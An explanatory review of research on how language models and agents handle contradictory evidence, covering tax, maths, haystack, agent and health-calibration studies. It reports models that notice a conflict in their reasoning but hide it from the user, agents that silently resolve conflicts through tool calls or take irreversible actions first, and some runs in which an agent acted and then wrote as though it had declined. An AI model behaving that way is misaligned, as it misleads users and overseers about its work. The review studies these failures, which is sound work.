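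Most of the models abstained far more often when a fact was missing, so they were able to use the "null" option. The exception was Qwen3.7-Plus, which abstained on only 27% of the cases with a missing fact and answered $0 on nearly half of them, so its handling of missing facts was not much safer. But the difference in abstention could come partly from the kind of fact involved, because the researchers removed only numbers and contradicted only categories, such as "married". They did this because a reader can often infer a missing category from context and may take two conflicting numbers for an update.

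In the second half of the study, each model received the same material in a separate call and judged only whether the facts were sufficient and consistent, choosing "none", "missing" or "contradiction". The accurate models now flagged at least three-quarters of the contradictions. GPT-5 mini, which had ignored the added sentence about Alice and Bob when working out their tax, chose "contradiction" and explained that the facts described the couple as filing both jointly and separately.

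The check's success rate depended on the type of contradiction. The accurate models flagged 95–97% of conflicts over filing status and 78–83% of those over marital status, but only 30–59% of those over dependants. A typical dependant case mentions a child and then states that the taxpayer has no dependants. Both can be true, because a child counts as a dependant only after passing tests of age, residence and support. Some of the misses are therefore correct readings of the law, and a model may have been right to calculate the tax in those cases. But this can't explain why the models abstained so rarely overall. Even if all of Qwen's abstentions fell on the 87 cases about marital or filing status, it would have abstained on only 18% of them.

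### A gate made from one extra call

Sadowski and Chudziak then combined the two calls in a "contradiction gate", which runs the check alongside the calculation and replaces the answer with "null" whenever the check returns "contradiction". With the gate, the six models abstained on 70–83% of the contradictory cases. The accurate models gave the clean-case answer less often than before, on 11–15% of those cases.

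The gate requires one more model call and loses some correct answers. The check wrongly flagged between 0% and 5.5% of the clean cases, depending on the model. As a result, accuracy on clean cases fell by 5.1 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and 4.0 for Kimi, and by 0.4 points or not at all for the other models. If 20 of every 1,000 tax files contained a contradiction, GPT-5 mini's check would catch about 15 of them and wrongly stop about 54 consistent files.

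The gate works because it ignores the "missing" label. A gate that stopped whenever a model reported any problem with the input would have rejected most of the clean cases, since on those the models chose "missing" 80% of the time and "none" only 17.5%. The case descriptions leave out details that a strict reader could ask for, such as the taxpayer's age or itemised deductions, and the models cited these omissions.

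The researchers also tested whether simply running a model again would have helped as much as telling it to check. They compared each accurate model's answers across its three runs and flagged any case where the answers disagreed. This caught only 11–35% of the contradictions, and it also flagged 3–14% of the clean cases. The instruction to check therefore seems to matter more than the extra call. But most of the models ran at a setting that makes their answers nearly the same each time. This put repetition at some disadvantage, because more varied answers might have disagreed more often.

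Even when the gate works, the user receives no answer and no explanation. The gate stops the system from silently resolving the contradiction, but the user won't learn of the contradiction unless someone passes on the result of the check.

### Did the models have room to mention the conflict?

A human tax preparer who found both sentences might calculate the tax on the likelier reading and add a note about the conflict, but the models in the tax study could not add notes. The instructions also told them to answer "null" only if the facts did not determine an answer, and a model that took one sentence for a mistake might reasonably conclude that the facts did determine one. The models rarely abstained, but they might have mentioned the conflict if asked to write a letter to the client.

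The researchers also saw only the final output, so they cannot tell whether a model noticed the conflict while calculating and then picked a side, or never noticed it. They suggest recording the models' reasoning to find out.

In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) planted errors in 1,200 maths problems and let models answer freely. They posed each problem both with and without an instruction to check for errors. In one example, a library has 50 books, half of them in English, 10% in German and the rest in Spanish, but a later sentence gives the German share as 20%. A model can use the first figure and answer "20 Spanish books", or it can point out that the two German figures conflict.

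| Model | Reported the error unprompted | Reported it when told to check |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2% | 77.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 73.2% |
| o3-mini | 14.4% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% |
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% |

DeepSeek-V3 had the highest unprompted rate of the 15 models tested. Half of the problems contain a mistake in a partly worked solution instead of a contradiction, so the rates cover both kinds of flaw. Models caught direct contradictions more easily than the subtler errors, so their rates for contradictions alone were probably higher. Still, the gap between the two columns is large for every model, even though models in this test were free to add a sentence about the flaw.

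This study also gives partial evidence about the models' reasoning, which was not visible in the tax study. Li and colleagues report that some reasoning models noticed an inconsistency while working but left it out of their answer. Response lengths also suggest this. On the easiest problems, o3-mini wrote nearly four times as much when the problem contained an error, although it reported only 14.4% of the errors across all the problems. Some of the answers in the tax study that didn't mention the conflict may also have come from models that had noticed it, but the number is unknown.

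Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning makes models more likely to report contradictions. The four accurate models in the tax study all reason step by step, and three of them abstained on fewer than 5% of the contradictions. In the maths study, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B reported 35.3% of the errors with its reasoning mode on and 24.7% with it off, but o4-mini, also a reasoning model, came last. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested models on chains of logical premises, one of which contradicts the others. Five models trained to follow instructions never detected the contradiction and usually answered "True", while models trained to reason did better but were still unreliable.

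A similar gap appears when instructions, rather than evidence, conflict. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models two opposing roles to play at once. The models acknowledged the incompatibility in 72% of direct checks but stated it in only 22% of ordinary answers.

### Three capitals for one country

In *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, Kurfalı and Östling (2025) tested what models do when a document gives several incompatible answers to a question. They adapted a standard test in which a researcher hides one fact (the needle) in a long text (the haystack) and asks the model for it. Their version hides three mutually exclusive facts in about 5,000 words of Wikipedia text. For example, the text names three different capitals for an invented country, Xaltruvia: Dralveth, Fyrundell and Zequarith. The model then receives the question "What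 is the capital of Xaltruvia?" followed by the word "Answer:".

The researchers sorted the answers into three classes. A "single" answer mentions exactly one of the names, and a "mixed" answer offers more than one as plausible. A "refused" answer declines to choose, expresses uncertainty or says the information is unavailable.

| Model | Single | Mixed | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.2% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
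| GPT-4.1-nano | 97.0% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 94% | 5.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.5% | 7.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.3% | 11.7% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.9% | 22.2% | 0.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.4% | 14.6% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.6% | 24.6% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0% | 30.7% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64.6% | 22.2% | 13.2% |
| Average | 82.6% | 14.2% | 3.1% |

On average, then, at most about 17% of answers alerted the reader to a problem. The true share may be lower, because a mixed answer can list two names without saying that they can't both be right, and a model may refuse because it failed to find any of the three.

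But the table leaves out the two strongest models the researchers tried, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In a pilot with 50 of the texts, both consistently detected the conflict and typically refused to commit to one name. Kurfalı and Östling did not test them further, partly because their behaviour was so consistent and partly to save money. The averages therefore describe small and mid-sized models, and the pilot suggests that larger models of the same period could report a conflict this blatant without being asked to.

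Kurfalı and Östling point out in *Conflict Blindness*, a 2026 talk, that a single answer in this test, such as "Dralveth", differs from a hallucination because it has support in the text. A program that checks answers by looking for a supporting sentence would approve the answer, even though other sentences in the same text contradict it.

### Removing the one-name rule

The same researchers followed up with newer models and more natural material in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (Östling and Kurfalı, 2026). The haystack was a collection of news articles in one or two of five languages, and the two needles were passing remarks in different articles. One article mentions John Delcroft as the original lead vocalist of the band Cinderfax, and another gives that role to John Ashwren. The model is asked who the original lead vocalist was.

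The 12 models hardly ever gave both names. Given about 1,000 words of articles in two languages, GPT-5.2 never gave both names in 2,400 attempts. GPT-5 mini gave both most often, at 23 times. Given 25,000 words, GPT-5.2 gave both names 13 times. Some of the weaker models gave neither name when the texts were longer, and Yi-1.5-9B did so in 55% of attempts.

The objection about format is stronger here than in the tax study, because the prompt told the models to answer with only the full name. A model that gave two names or added a warning would have disobeyed the user. The researchers therefore repeated part of the experiment without that instruction. The table shows how often each model gave both names out of 3,000 attempts, some with articles in one language and some with articles in two.

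| Model and length of text | Told to give only the name | Free to comment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, 1,000 words | 2 | 1,113 |
| GPT-5 nano, 1,000 words | 1 | 367 |
| GPT-5 nano, 25,000 words | 0 | 12 |

The instruction clearly accounted for much of GPT-5.2's failure to report conflicts. Without it, the model gave both names in 37% of attempts on short texts. It gave only one name in the other 63%, even though nothing in the prompt discouraged it from mentioning the second. GPT-5 nano reported about 12% of the conflicts in short texts and almost none in long ones. GPT-5.2 was not tested on long texts without the instruction, so its rate there is unknown.

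These cases may not be strict contradictions, since a newspaper can have two editors and a company can change its chief executive between two articles. That is a fair reason not to refuse an answer, but a model still shouldn't present one name as the only one in the articles, because someone who asked for the chief executive would want to know about both.

Östling and Kurfalı's results are also limited because they set the reasoning models to their lowest level of effort, on the grounds that people rarely pay for long reasoning on a simple lookup. They acknowledge that the same models might report more conflicts with more effort. In the tax study, models could reason as they normally would but could not add comments. In the maths study they could do both, but the models dated from early 2025 or before. None of the three studies tested a 2026 model with both normal reasoning and room to comment.

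### Which side a silent answer takes

If a model chooses one side without saying so, the user has reason to care how it chooses. In the Xaltruvia test, the models had strong preferences among the three names, even though all three were invented and there was no good basis for a choice. Kurfalı and Östling measured these preferences in the eight openly downloadable models by comparing the probabilities each model assigned to the names.

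Repetition had the most consistent effect. When one name appeared five times and the other conditions stayed at their baseline, the odds that a model would favour it rose by a factor of 2.3 (Llama 3.3 70B) to 63 (Llama 3.1 8B). Repetition can be good evidence if independent witnesses agree, but here one document repeated the same statement. The same thing can happen in an investigator's file when several reports copy one log entry.

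Position also affected the models' answers, though they differed in which position they favoured. Gemma 2 27B chose the last name 96% of the time when the three statements were spread out near the end of the text. The sound or spelling of a name could matter too. Llama 3.1 8B strongly disfavoured "Zequarith", while Qwen2.5 3B tended to prefer it. Repetition and position also affected answers when the researchers asked who won the Eurovision Song Contest and used real countries as the rival answers.

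A model's explanation of its choice may not reveal a stable rule. Qwen2.5 32B was one of the few models whose output mentioned the conflict. It justified its choice in one arrangement of a document by the name coming last, and in another arrangement of the same document by repetition.

In the multilingual study, the language of a statement sometimes determined which answer a model gave. The researchers swapped the languages of the two conflicting statements and looked for cases in which the model switched names to stay with the same language. When one of the languages was Russian, the model usually stayed with the other. In 120 comparisons of English with Russian in the longest texts, GPT-5 mini favoured the English statement 93 times and the Russian one 4 times. The models could generally find the name in Russian articles when there was no conflicting statement, so difficulty reading Russian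 doesn't explain this. Many models also favoured statements in the language of the question, so two people who ask about the same file in different languages may get different answers, neither of which mentions the conflict.

### The same gap in 2024

*WikiContradict* already showed the difference between finding a conflict and reporting it. It took real contradictions that Wikipedia's editors had tagged, verified the tags, and paired the conflicting passages with questions whose answers depend on which passage the reader believes. The full collection has 253 such items, and people graded five models' answers to 48 of them.

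When asked only to answer from the two passages, GPT-4 gave a fully correct answer 6.3% of the time and Llama 3 70B 10.4% of the time. When the prompt asked the models to pay attention to conflicting information, GPT-4's score rose only to 10.4%, while Llama's rose to 43.8%. Nearly all of Llama's improvement came from explicit contradictions, where its score rose from 13.3% to 60.0%. On implicit contradictions, it rose from 5.9% to 17.6%.

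These scores understate how often the models mentioned a conflict. A fully correct answer had to give both versions, make clear that they conflict and prefer neither. An answer that gave both but argued for one counted as only partly correct, although a reader would still learn of the disagreement. Mistral 7B in particular often answered this way. Still, the researchers found that models typically relied on one passage and disregarded the other.

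When asked directly whether the passages contradicted each other, GPT-4 identified the conflict and gave a reasonable explanation in about 88% of cases. But when the researchers rewrote the passages so that they agreed, GPT-4 recognised only 44% of the pairs as free of conflict and wrongly reported a contradiction in the rest. Part of its success may therefore have come from a tendency to agree that there was a contradiction. The checks in the 2026 tax study don't have this weakness, since the models wrongly reported a contradiction in at most 5.5% of cases that had none.

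Later attempts to get more disclosure by asking for it have had mixed results. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) told a very small model, Qwen 0.8B, to describe any disagreement between two documents before answering, and it did so in 35.3% of cases. Liu and colleagues had three larger models answer 100 contested questions from web passages that disagreed. About half of the claims in the answers were supported by some passages and opposed by others. Prompts that asked for balance barely changed this share, which went from 51% to 50% for GPT-5.4 Mini. However, the disagreements were mostly differences of opinion, and each claim was scored separately, so an answer that presented each side in its own sentence could still score badly.

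## Do agents report conflicts between sources they gather themselves?

Agents often fail to report conflicts between the sources they gather. In the test closest to this question, 17 models averaged 28% on tasks with conflicting evidence, and the best scored 40%.

An agent works in several steps and calls tools, such as a search engine or a file reader, to finish a task. Collecting its own evidence gives it new ways to go wrong. Suppose someone asks an agent who copied the confidential file from Dana's workstation. The agent first opens the workstation log, which places Dana at the keyboard at 18:20. Having found a plausible culprit, it may never open the door record or the guard's report. If it does open them, it already has an answer in mind when it reads them. If it can also take action, it could lock Dana's account before it reads a record that casts doubt on the log. The person who asked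 may then see only a short message about the locked account, while the records stay in a transcript that nobody reads.

### Tasks with conflicting records

In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The researchers changed one thing between the two versions of each task, so that an agent should complete the original but hold off on the altered version. In 30 pairs, the change makes the evidence conflict. In one of these, the agent has to match two peaks in a user's heart rate with logs of location and symptoms. In the altered version, the GPS log gives inconsistent locations for the second peak.

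In half of the 30 pairs, the agent must provide information, and in the other half it must take an action, such as sending an email or changing a file. An agent passes the altered version if it clearly reports the discrepancy and, on action tasks, does not take the disputed action. A program checks the agent's tool calls, and GPT-5.4 judges its final message. The main score counts a pair only if the agent also completes the consistent version, so an agent that reported a discrepancy every time would score zero.

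| Model | Both versions right | Altered version right, among tasks whose consistent version the agent completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.0% | 52.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.7% | 40.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 33.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-5 | 33.3% | 37.7% |
| GLM-5 | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30.0% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.0% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 26.9% | 30.0% |
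| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.7% | 31.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26.7% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.8% | 27.7% |
| GPT-4o | 16.9% | 22.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.4% | 22.2% |

The order of the models means little, because Opus 4.7 leads by a single pair, worth about three percentage points, and each model attempted each task only once. The low scores are more informative. Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the benchmark's eight kinds of problem, whereas the models averaged 67% when a tool was missing. They could generally do the tasks, since their success rate was 43 points higher on the consistent versions than on the altered ones.

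Some of the tasks told the agent to compare records. In one, the user asked it to open a policy document, verify that its metadata and title showed the approved 2024 version, confirm this against a registry, and then write a briefing. The metadata gave 2024 but the registry gave 2025, and some models still wrote the briefing. This is worse than the failures in the tax study, where the models had no instruction to check anything while calculating.

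In some of the 30 pairs, a record contradicts the user's own request rather than another gathered source, as when the user mentions a meeting at 2 pm and the calendar has it at 3 pm. The scores combine both kinds of conflict. A few of the tasks may also be faulty. Three outside annotators reviewed five of the conflicting-evidence pairs, and two of them judged one pair to be badly designed.

### Noticing a conflict without mentioning it

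An agent that doesn't mention a conflict may never have opened one of the records, may have read both without noticing the problem, or may have noticed it and left it out. The logs of tool calls in AgentAbstain show what information an agent received, but not how it interpreted that information. Liu and colleagues looked at the three kinds of task in which the problem emerges only during the work: conflicting evidence, failing tools and newly discovered risks. In 74% of the failures, a tool had already returned the information that should have stopped the agent. The other 26% include cases where the agent had not yet obtained the information it needed, which could not happen to a model with all the evidence in its prompt.

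Reasoning traces give better evidence of whether agents notice conflicts. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models one of three tools: a web search, a second language model that summarised documents, or a program that ran code. They altered the tools' output to include a wrong answer. Most of the resulting conflicts were between a tool's output and what the model knew or could work out. For example, all 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered "Albert II" after reading altered search results. The study therefore offers only indirect evidence about conflicts between two gathered sources.

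The agents repeated plausible errors in their final answers in 68.0% of cases for web search, 40.1% for summaries and 35.5% for code. The rates were still 56.4%, 26.8% and 33.5% on items that the same model had answered correctly without the tool. Only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated an error from search or code included a warning to the user that something might be wrong. One model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, wrote two-thirds of those warnings, and without it the rate was 1.5%.

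Yang and colleagues then examined the reasoning behind answers that contained plausible errors. They had full traces for two models from Alibaba's Qwen family.

| Model and tool | Answers | Reasoning mentions a conflict | Reasoning contains the correct answer | Final answer warns the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, search | 731 | 49.9% | 17.6% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, search | 670 | 59.3% | 28.5% | 0% |
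| Qwen3-30B, code | 355 | 87.9% | 73.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, code | 173 | 96.0% | 64.2% | 6.9% |

The column for mentioned conflicts somewhat overcounts them, because it includes remarks about rounding, formatting or the way the code ran. A correct answer in the model's reasoning is harder to produce by accident. In 259 of its 355 arithmetic answers, Qwen3-30B had the right figure in its reasoning but gave the user the wrong one without a warning. These models can therefore notice a conflict without mentioning it. The table leaves out cases in which a model noticed the error and rejected it, so it doesn't show how often noticing helps.

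The other models' results are harder to interpret. GPT-5.4-mini mentioned a conflict in 14.6% of the search cases and 4.1% of the code cases, but OpenAI provides only summaries of its models' reasoning, which can omit doubts that the full reasoning contained.

Some of this trust in tools was reasonable. Agents often called the tool again when its output was wrong, especially when running code, but the researchers had distorted the repeat results in the same way, so the second result seemed to confirm the first. The agents were also more sceptical when they could easily do the calculation themselves, accepting 13% of plausible false results for additions and 57% for logarithms. A person might likewise trust a calculator over mental arithmetic. That could justify giving the tool's figure, but it's a poor reason for hiding the disagreement from the user.

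The study also tested whether models treat information differently when they fetch it themselves. Six models adopted 40.2% of the false code results when these came from a tool they had called, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output in the prompt. For search results, the rates were similar, at 75.4% and 77.4%. The code conditions also differed in other ways, since models with the tool were told to use it. Even so, a model that handles evidence well in a prompt may not do so as an agent.

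### When the reply is an action

Agents can finish a task without writing to the user. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) tested three openly downloadable models with two conflicting sources of guidance. One was a memory, a saved note about the user's habits and preferences. The other was a skill, a developer's instructions for a type of task. In one scenario, the memory records that the user always deploys software to an older server, while the skill requires a new server and lists the old one as obsolete. The user asks the agent to start the deployment.

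The models said nothing about the conflict in 89.0% of 1,383 runs. In 887 runs they resolved the conflict by calling a tool, and 98.8% of those calls came with no text. Someone who saw only the finished deployment would have no reason to suspect that the agent had chosen between two servers.

These figures understate how often agents would report conflicts in ordinary use. The test gave each model only one turn, whereas an agent normally sees the result of its tool call and then writes a closing message, in which it could mention the conflict. Pandey describes disclosure in these runs as "structurally unavailable". In the 506 replies where the models did write something, they disclosed the conflict about 30% of the time, naming it or explaining their choice in 70 and stopping to ask the user in 82. The true share may be a little higher, because the simple word-matching rule used to sort the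 replies would miss unusual phrasing.

The 52 scenarios are also split equally among facts, output formats, procedures and permissions, so many of the conflicts are not contradictions between statements of fact. A user who likes one-sentence confirmations conflicts with a skill that demands a 300-word report, but neither is false. Even the conflict over the two servers could be between an outdated note and a newer instruction. And since both sources were already in the prompt, the models didn't have to find them. The study is good evidence that a tool call can hide a choice, but weak evidence of how often agents hide contradictions they have found in records.

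A closing message is also of limited use if the action can't be undone. In AgentAbstain, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the user's instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have held off, it acted and then wrote as though it had declined. The models were no more careful when a task involved changing something. Across all eight kinds of problem, they held off correctly in 58.5% of action tasks and 61.8% of information tasks.

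### Do stronger models report more?

Stronger models seem less likely to accept false tool results, but there is little evidence that they report more conflicts. On a subset of 90 search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted the planted error in 49–59% of cases. The 14 models in the main test, most of them smaller, averaged 68.0% on the full set of 418. On questions they could answer unaided, the stronger models repeated the error in 33–40% of cases, against a main-test average of 56.4%. Part of the gap could come from the choice of questions, and Gemini 3.7 Flash adopted the error less often than any of the four, at 41.1% on the full set. Reasoning before answering cut the adoption of plausible search errors by 18 to 19 percentage points in both sizes of Qwen3.

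The conflicting-evidence scores in AgentAbstain don't rise steadily with newer or larger models. GPT-5.5 scored slightly below GPT-5, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored above the larger Sonnet 4.6. The 11 proprietary models averaged 28.5% and the six openly downloadable ones 26.1%. Across the whole benchmark, Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better when it should abstain than when it should act.

In Pandey's test, the larger of two Llama models disclosed conflicts less often. With no rule about which source should take priority, and with the memory placed last, the 70-billion-parameter version disclosed the conflict in 3 of its 40 written replies and the 8-billion version in 15 of 60. GPT-OSS-20B did so in 36 of 79, mostly by stopping to ask. How developers trained a model may therefore matter more than its size.

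*Era by Eon* reports an encouraging result for a newer model, Claude Fable 5.1. On a question that depends on conflicting amounts, models answered correctly in 7 of 36 runs, and six of those seven were by Claude Fable 5.1. This would be a large advance on the models in AgentAbstain if the difference held across many questions, but one question isn't enough to show that it does.

### Is it a failure to choose the better source?

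An agent may have good grounds for picking a side, since one record may be more recent, come from a more reliable source or fit better with everything else. The scoring scheme in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* gives credit for such a choice. It grades an answer from 1 to 7 by applying a series of checks and stopping at the first one the answer fails.

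The early checks cover whether the answer cites relevant documents, whether it cites more than one, and whether they are independent. If the retrieved documents disagree, the next check is whether the answer identifies the conflict. An answer that misses it gets a 4. One that acknowledges the disagreement but doesn't attribute each view to its source gets a 5. To earn a 7, an answer must also make a reasoned choice between the sources by weighing their authority, recency and internal consistency.

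The paper uses an example to show why grading only the final answer isn't enough. Four search agents all correctly answer "1945". The first relies on two independent sources, the second cites three pages that repeat a single source, the third ignores a document that disagrees, and the fourth cites that document as if it supported the answer.

The researchers examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant that had all passed a correctness check, and 33.2% cited several pages that traced back to the same origin. An agent that sides with three pages against one may therefore be choosing between only two sources, because the three could share an origin.

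The researchers rewrote the answers in the benchmark's 1,160 examples to produce each kind of success and failure, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often agents miss conflicts. They also used the grades to train a search agent, whose average grade rose from 2.83 to 4.19 and whose share of answers graded 5 or higher rose from 19.1% to 40.2%. An answer that misses a conflict can't get a 5, but one based on sources that agree can, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from handling conflicts better.

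AgentAbstain has a stricter rule for actions. An agent can pass an information task by reporting the conflict clearly, but it fails an action task if it takes the disputed action, however well it explains its choice. This rule makes sense for payments and deletions, but less so for easily reversed actions such as saving a draft, where a human assistant might go ahead and note the discrepancy.

An agent that has good reason to pick one side of a conflict should count as successful if it reports the conflict, explains its choice, and asks the user first when a mistake would be hard to undo. Failing to report the conflict is harder to defend, even if the agent picks the right side, because the user can't check its reasons. This matters especially for security agents reading records that an attacker may have forged. The exception is an obvious mistake that the other sources expose, like the wrong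 date for *Prison Break*.

Telling an agent which source to follow can make it less likely to raise a conflict with the user. Pandey repeated the scenarios with an instruction that the developer's skill must always take precedence over the user's memory, but with no instruction to tell the user about conflicts. GPT-OSS-20B stopped to ask the user in 31 of 79 written replies (39%) without the instruction and 11 of 53 (21%) with it. Where the memory forbade an action that the skill required, such as migrating a database without the user's approval, the model went ahead in 28% of runs without the instruction and 90% with it.

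## Does a model's confidence fall when the evidence conflicts?

A model's confidence usually falls a little when the evidence conflicts, but often by much less than its accuracy does, which leaves the model overconfident. Most of the research showing this used small, openly downloadable models and measured confidence from token probabilities. Researchers know less about the confidence models state to users, especially in the leading models of 2026.

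### How far confidence should fall

Bayes' rule gives the right answer in simple cases. For a claim $H$ and a piece of evidence $E$, it can be written in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

The odds of a claim after seeing evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a witness who is right 80% of the time reports that Dana was in the office at 18:20. He would report this with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false, so his report multiplies the odds by four. An equally reliable witness's report that she was out divides the odds by four. The table starts from even odds that she was in.

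| Reports | Odds that she was in | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One witness (80% reliable) reports that she was in | 4 to 1 | 0.80 |
| Two such witnesses agree that she was in | 16 to 1 | 0.94 |
| Two such witnesses disagree | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| A 90% reliable witness reports that she was in, an 80% reliable one that she was out | 9 to 4 | 0.69 |

The calculation assumes that the witnesses made up their minds independently. If one just repeated the other, their agreement counts as no more evidence than a single report, and the probability stays at 0.80.

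How far confidence should fall also depends on the starting point. Adding a conflicting report to a single report lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.50, but if there were no reports to begin with, adding two opposing ones leaves it at 0.50 because they cancel out. A probability of 0.50 can therefore mean that nobody saw Dana or that two people gave opposite accounts. Even when a model lowers its confidence by the right amount, its answer still needs to mention the conflict.

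Because of prior knowledge, a model can be right to become more confident when the evidence conflicts. Suppose a model has learned enough medicine to start with a probability of 0.90 that a treatment works, which is odds of 9 to 1. It then reads a page that falsely claims the treatment fails. If the model treats the page as 80% reliable, its probability should drop to 0.69. A true page of the same reliability should then bring it back to 0.90, even though the two pages contradict each other. Researchers therefore have to check whether a model's confidence still matches how often it is right, not only whether it rises or falls.

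### Health questions with one right page and one wrong one

In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), Chen, Zhang and Choi found that contradictions among sources only slightly changed the confidence of question-answering models that predate ChatGPT.

Han, Lan and Kilicoglu ran a more detailed test on newer models in May 2026 (*When Evidence Conflicts*). They used HealthContradict, a collection of 920 yes/no health questions, each with two web pages that take opposite sides. For a question about vaping, one page says vape pens may increase the risk of a serious lung condition, and the other says vaping is not harmful at all. The pages come from general web crawls, so many are informal advice rather than medical literature.

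The six models are small by current standards, with between 4 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Han and colleagues measured token-probability confidence by taking the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the model's next word, scaling them to add up to 1, and using the larger one. The models could not give any other answer, and the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in the two models that use it by default.

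To measure calibration, they sorted the answers into ten bands by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{10}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|a_m-c_m\right|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in band $m$ out of $n$ in total, $a_m$ is the share of those in the band that are correct, and $c_m$ is their average confidence. An error of 0.10 means confidence and accuracy differ by 10 percentage points on average. Each model answered every question under five conditions, and the table gives averages over the six models.

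| Pages supplied | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 0.151 |
| Correct page only | 91.6% | 0.057 |
| Incorrect page only | 42.5% | 0.456 |
| Both, correct page first | 82.5% | 0.084 |
| Both, incorrect page first | 71.4% | 0.168 |

Calibration was worst when the models read a single false page. That page contained no contradiction, so only the models' prior knowledge could have lowered their confidence. When they read a correct page followed by a false one, accuracy was almost the same as with no pages. Bayes' rule predicts this result if the two pages are equally convincing and cancel out. It also predicts that the order of the pages should make no difference, yet accuracy was 11 points lower when the false page came first.

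The next table shows what happened when the researchers added the incorrect page to the correct one. All changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy, correct page first | Confidence, correct page first | Accuracy, incorrect page first | Confidence, incorrect page first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −12.3 | −5.9 | −21.3 | −6.2 |
| Meditron3 8B | −11.9 | −7.8 | −19.1 | −9.7 |
| Phi-4 | −7.3 | −3.5 | −26.7 | −5.7 |
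| Qwen3 4B | −8.3 | −0.5 | −22.0 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | −4.1 | −0.8 | −19.3 | −1.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | −10.9 | −10.4 | −13.0 | −10.7 |
| Average | −9.1 | −4.8 | −20.2 | −6.0 |

Every model became less confident, but most did not lower their confidence enough. The problem was worst when the incorrect page came first, where accuracy fell by 20 points on average and confidence by only 6. The two Qwen3 models hardly changed their confidence, although they may have had some internal signal of the conflict that this measure misses. Even a small model can adjust about as much as it should. Qwen3.5 9B, the newest of the six, lowered its confidence by nearly as much as its accuracy fell, and its calibration error was at most 0.035 in either order.

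By contrast, adding a correct page before an incorrect one made four of the six models more certain, though their average confidence rose by no more than 2.5 points. The increase may have been reasonable, as in the treatment example, because the models could already answer most of the questions without any pages. The averages also include cases where a model switched to the other answer and was more confident in it.

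Reversing the order of the two pages changed 11.4% to 25.2% of the answers, depending on the model, but average confidence differed by only about one point between the two orders. One question was whether exercise can lower cholesterol. The page labelled correct states that workouts can raise the protective kind of cholesterol and reduce triglycerides, another blood fat. The other page states that exercise doesn't directly lower cholesterol. Qwen3 8B answered "yes" with a confidence of 1.000 when the correct page came first, and "no" with a confidence of 1.000 when it came second. Both pages could be true, but that doesn't justify certainty in opposite answers.

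### Using confidence to decide when to abstain

In the tax study, the accurate models rarely abstained on contradictory cases when the choice was left to them. A developer could instead have the system abstain whenever the model's confidence is low, but this helps only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones.

Han and colleagues tried this by keeping only the 75%, 50% or 25% of answers with the highest confidence. When the models were given both pages, with the incorrect one first, accuracy rose by about 6, 8 and 10 points respectively. When they were given only the incorrect page, accuracy fell by 1 to 2 points, so the highest-confidence answers were slightly less accurate than the rest.

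The researchers then designed a "conflict-aware" score for ranking the answers:

$$s=(1-\alpha)\,c-\alpha\, r$$

Here $c$ is the model's confidence, $r$ is the estimated probability that the answer is wrong despite high confidence, and $\alpha$, usually 0.5, sets the balance between them. A simple statistical classifier estimates $r$ from the model's confidence and from numerical summaries of the question and pages. Han and colleagues trained the classifier on 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest.

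| Share of questions the system aims to answer | Gain over confidence alone, both pages with the incorrect one first | Gain over confidence alone, incorrect page only |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3.6 points | 7.2 points |
| 50% | 10.4 points | 20.4 points |
| 25% | 14.4 points | 33.4 points |

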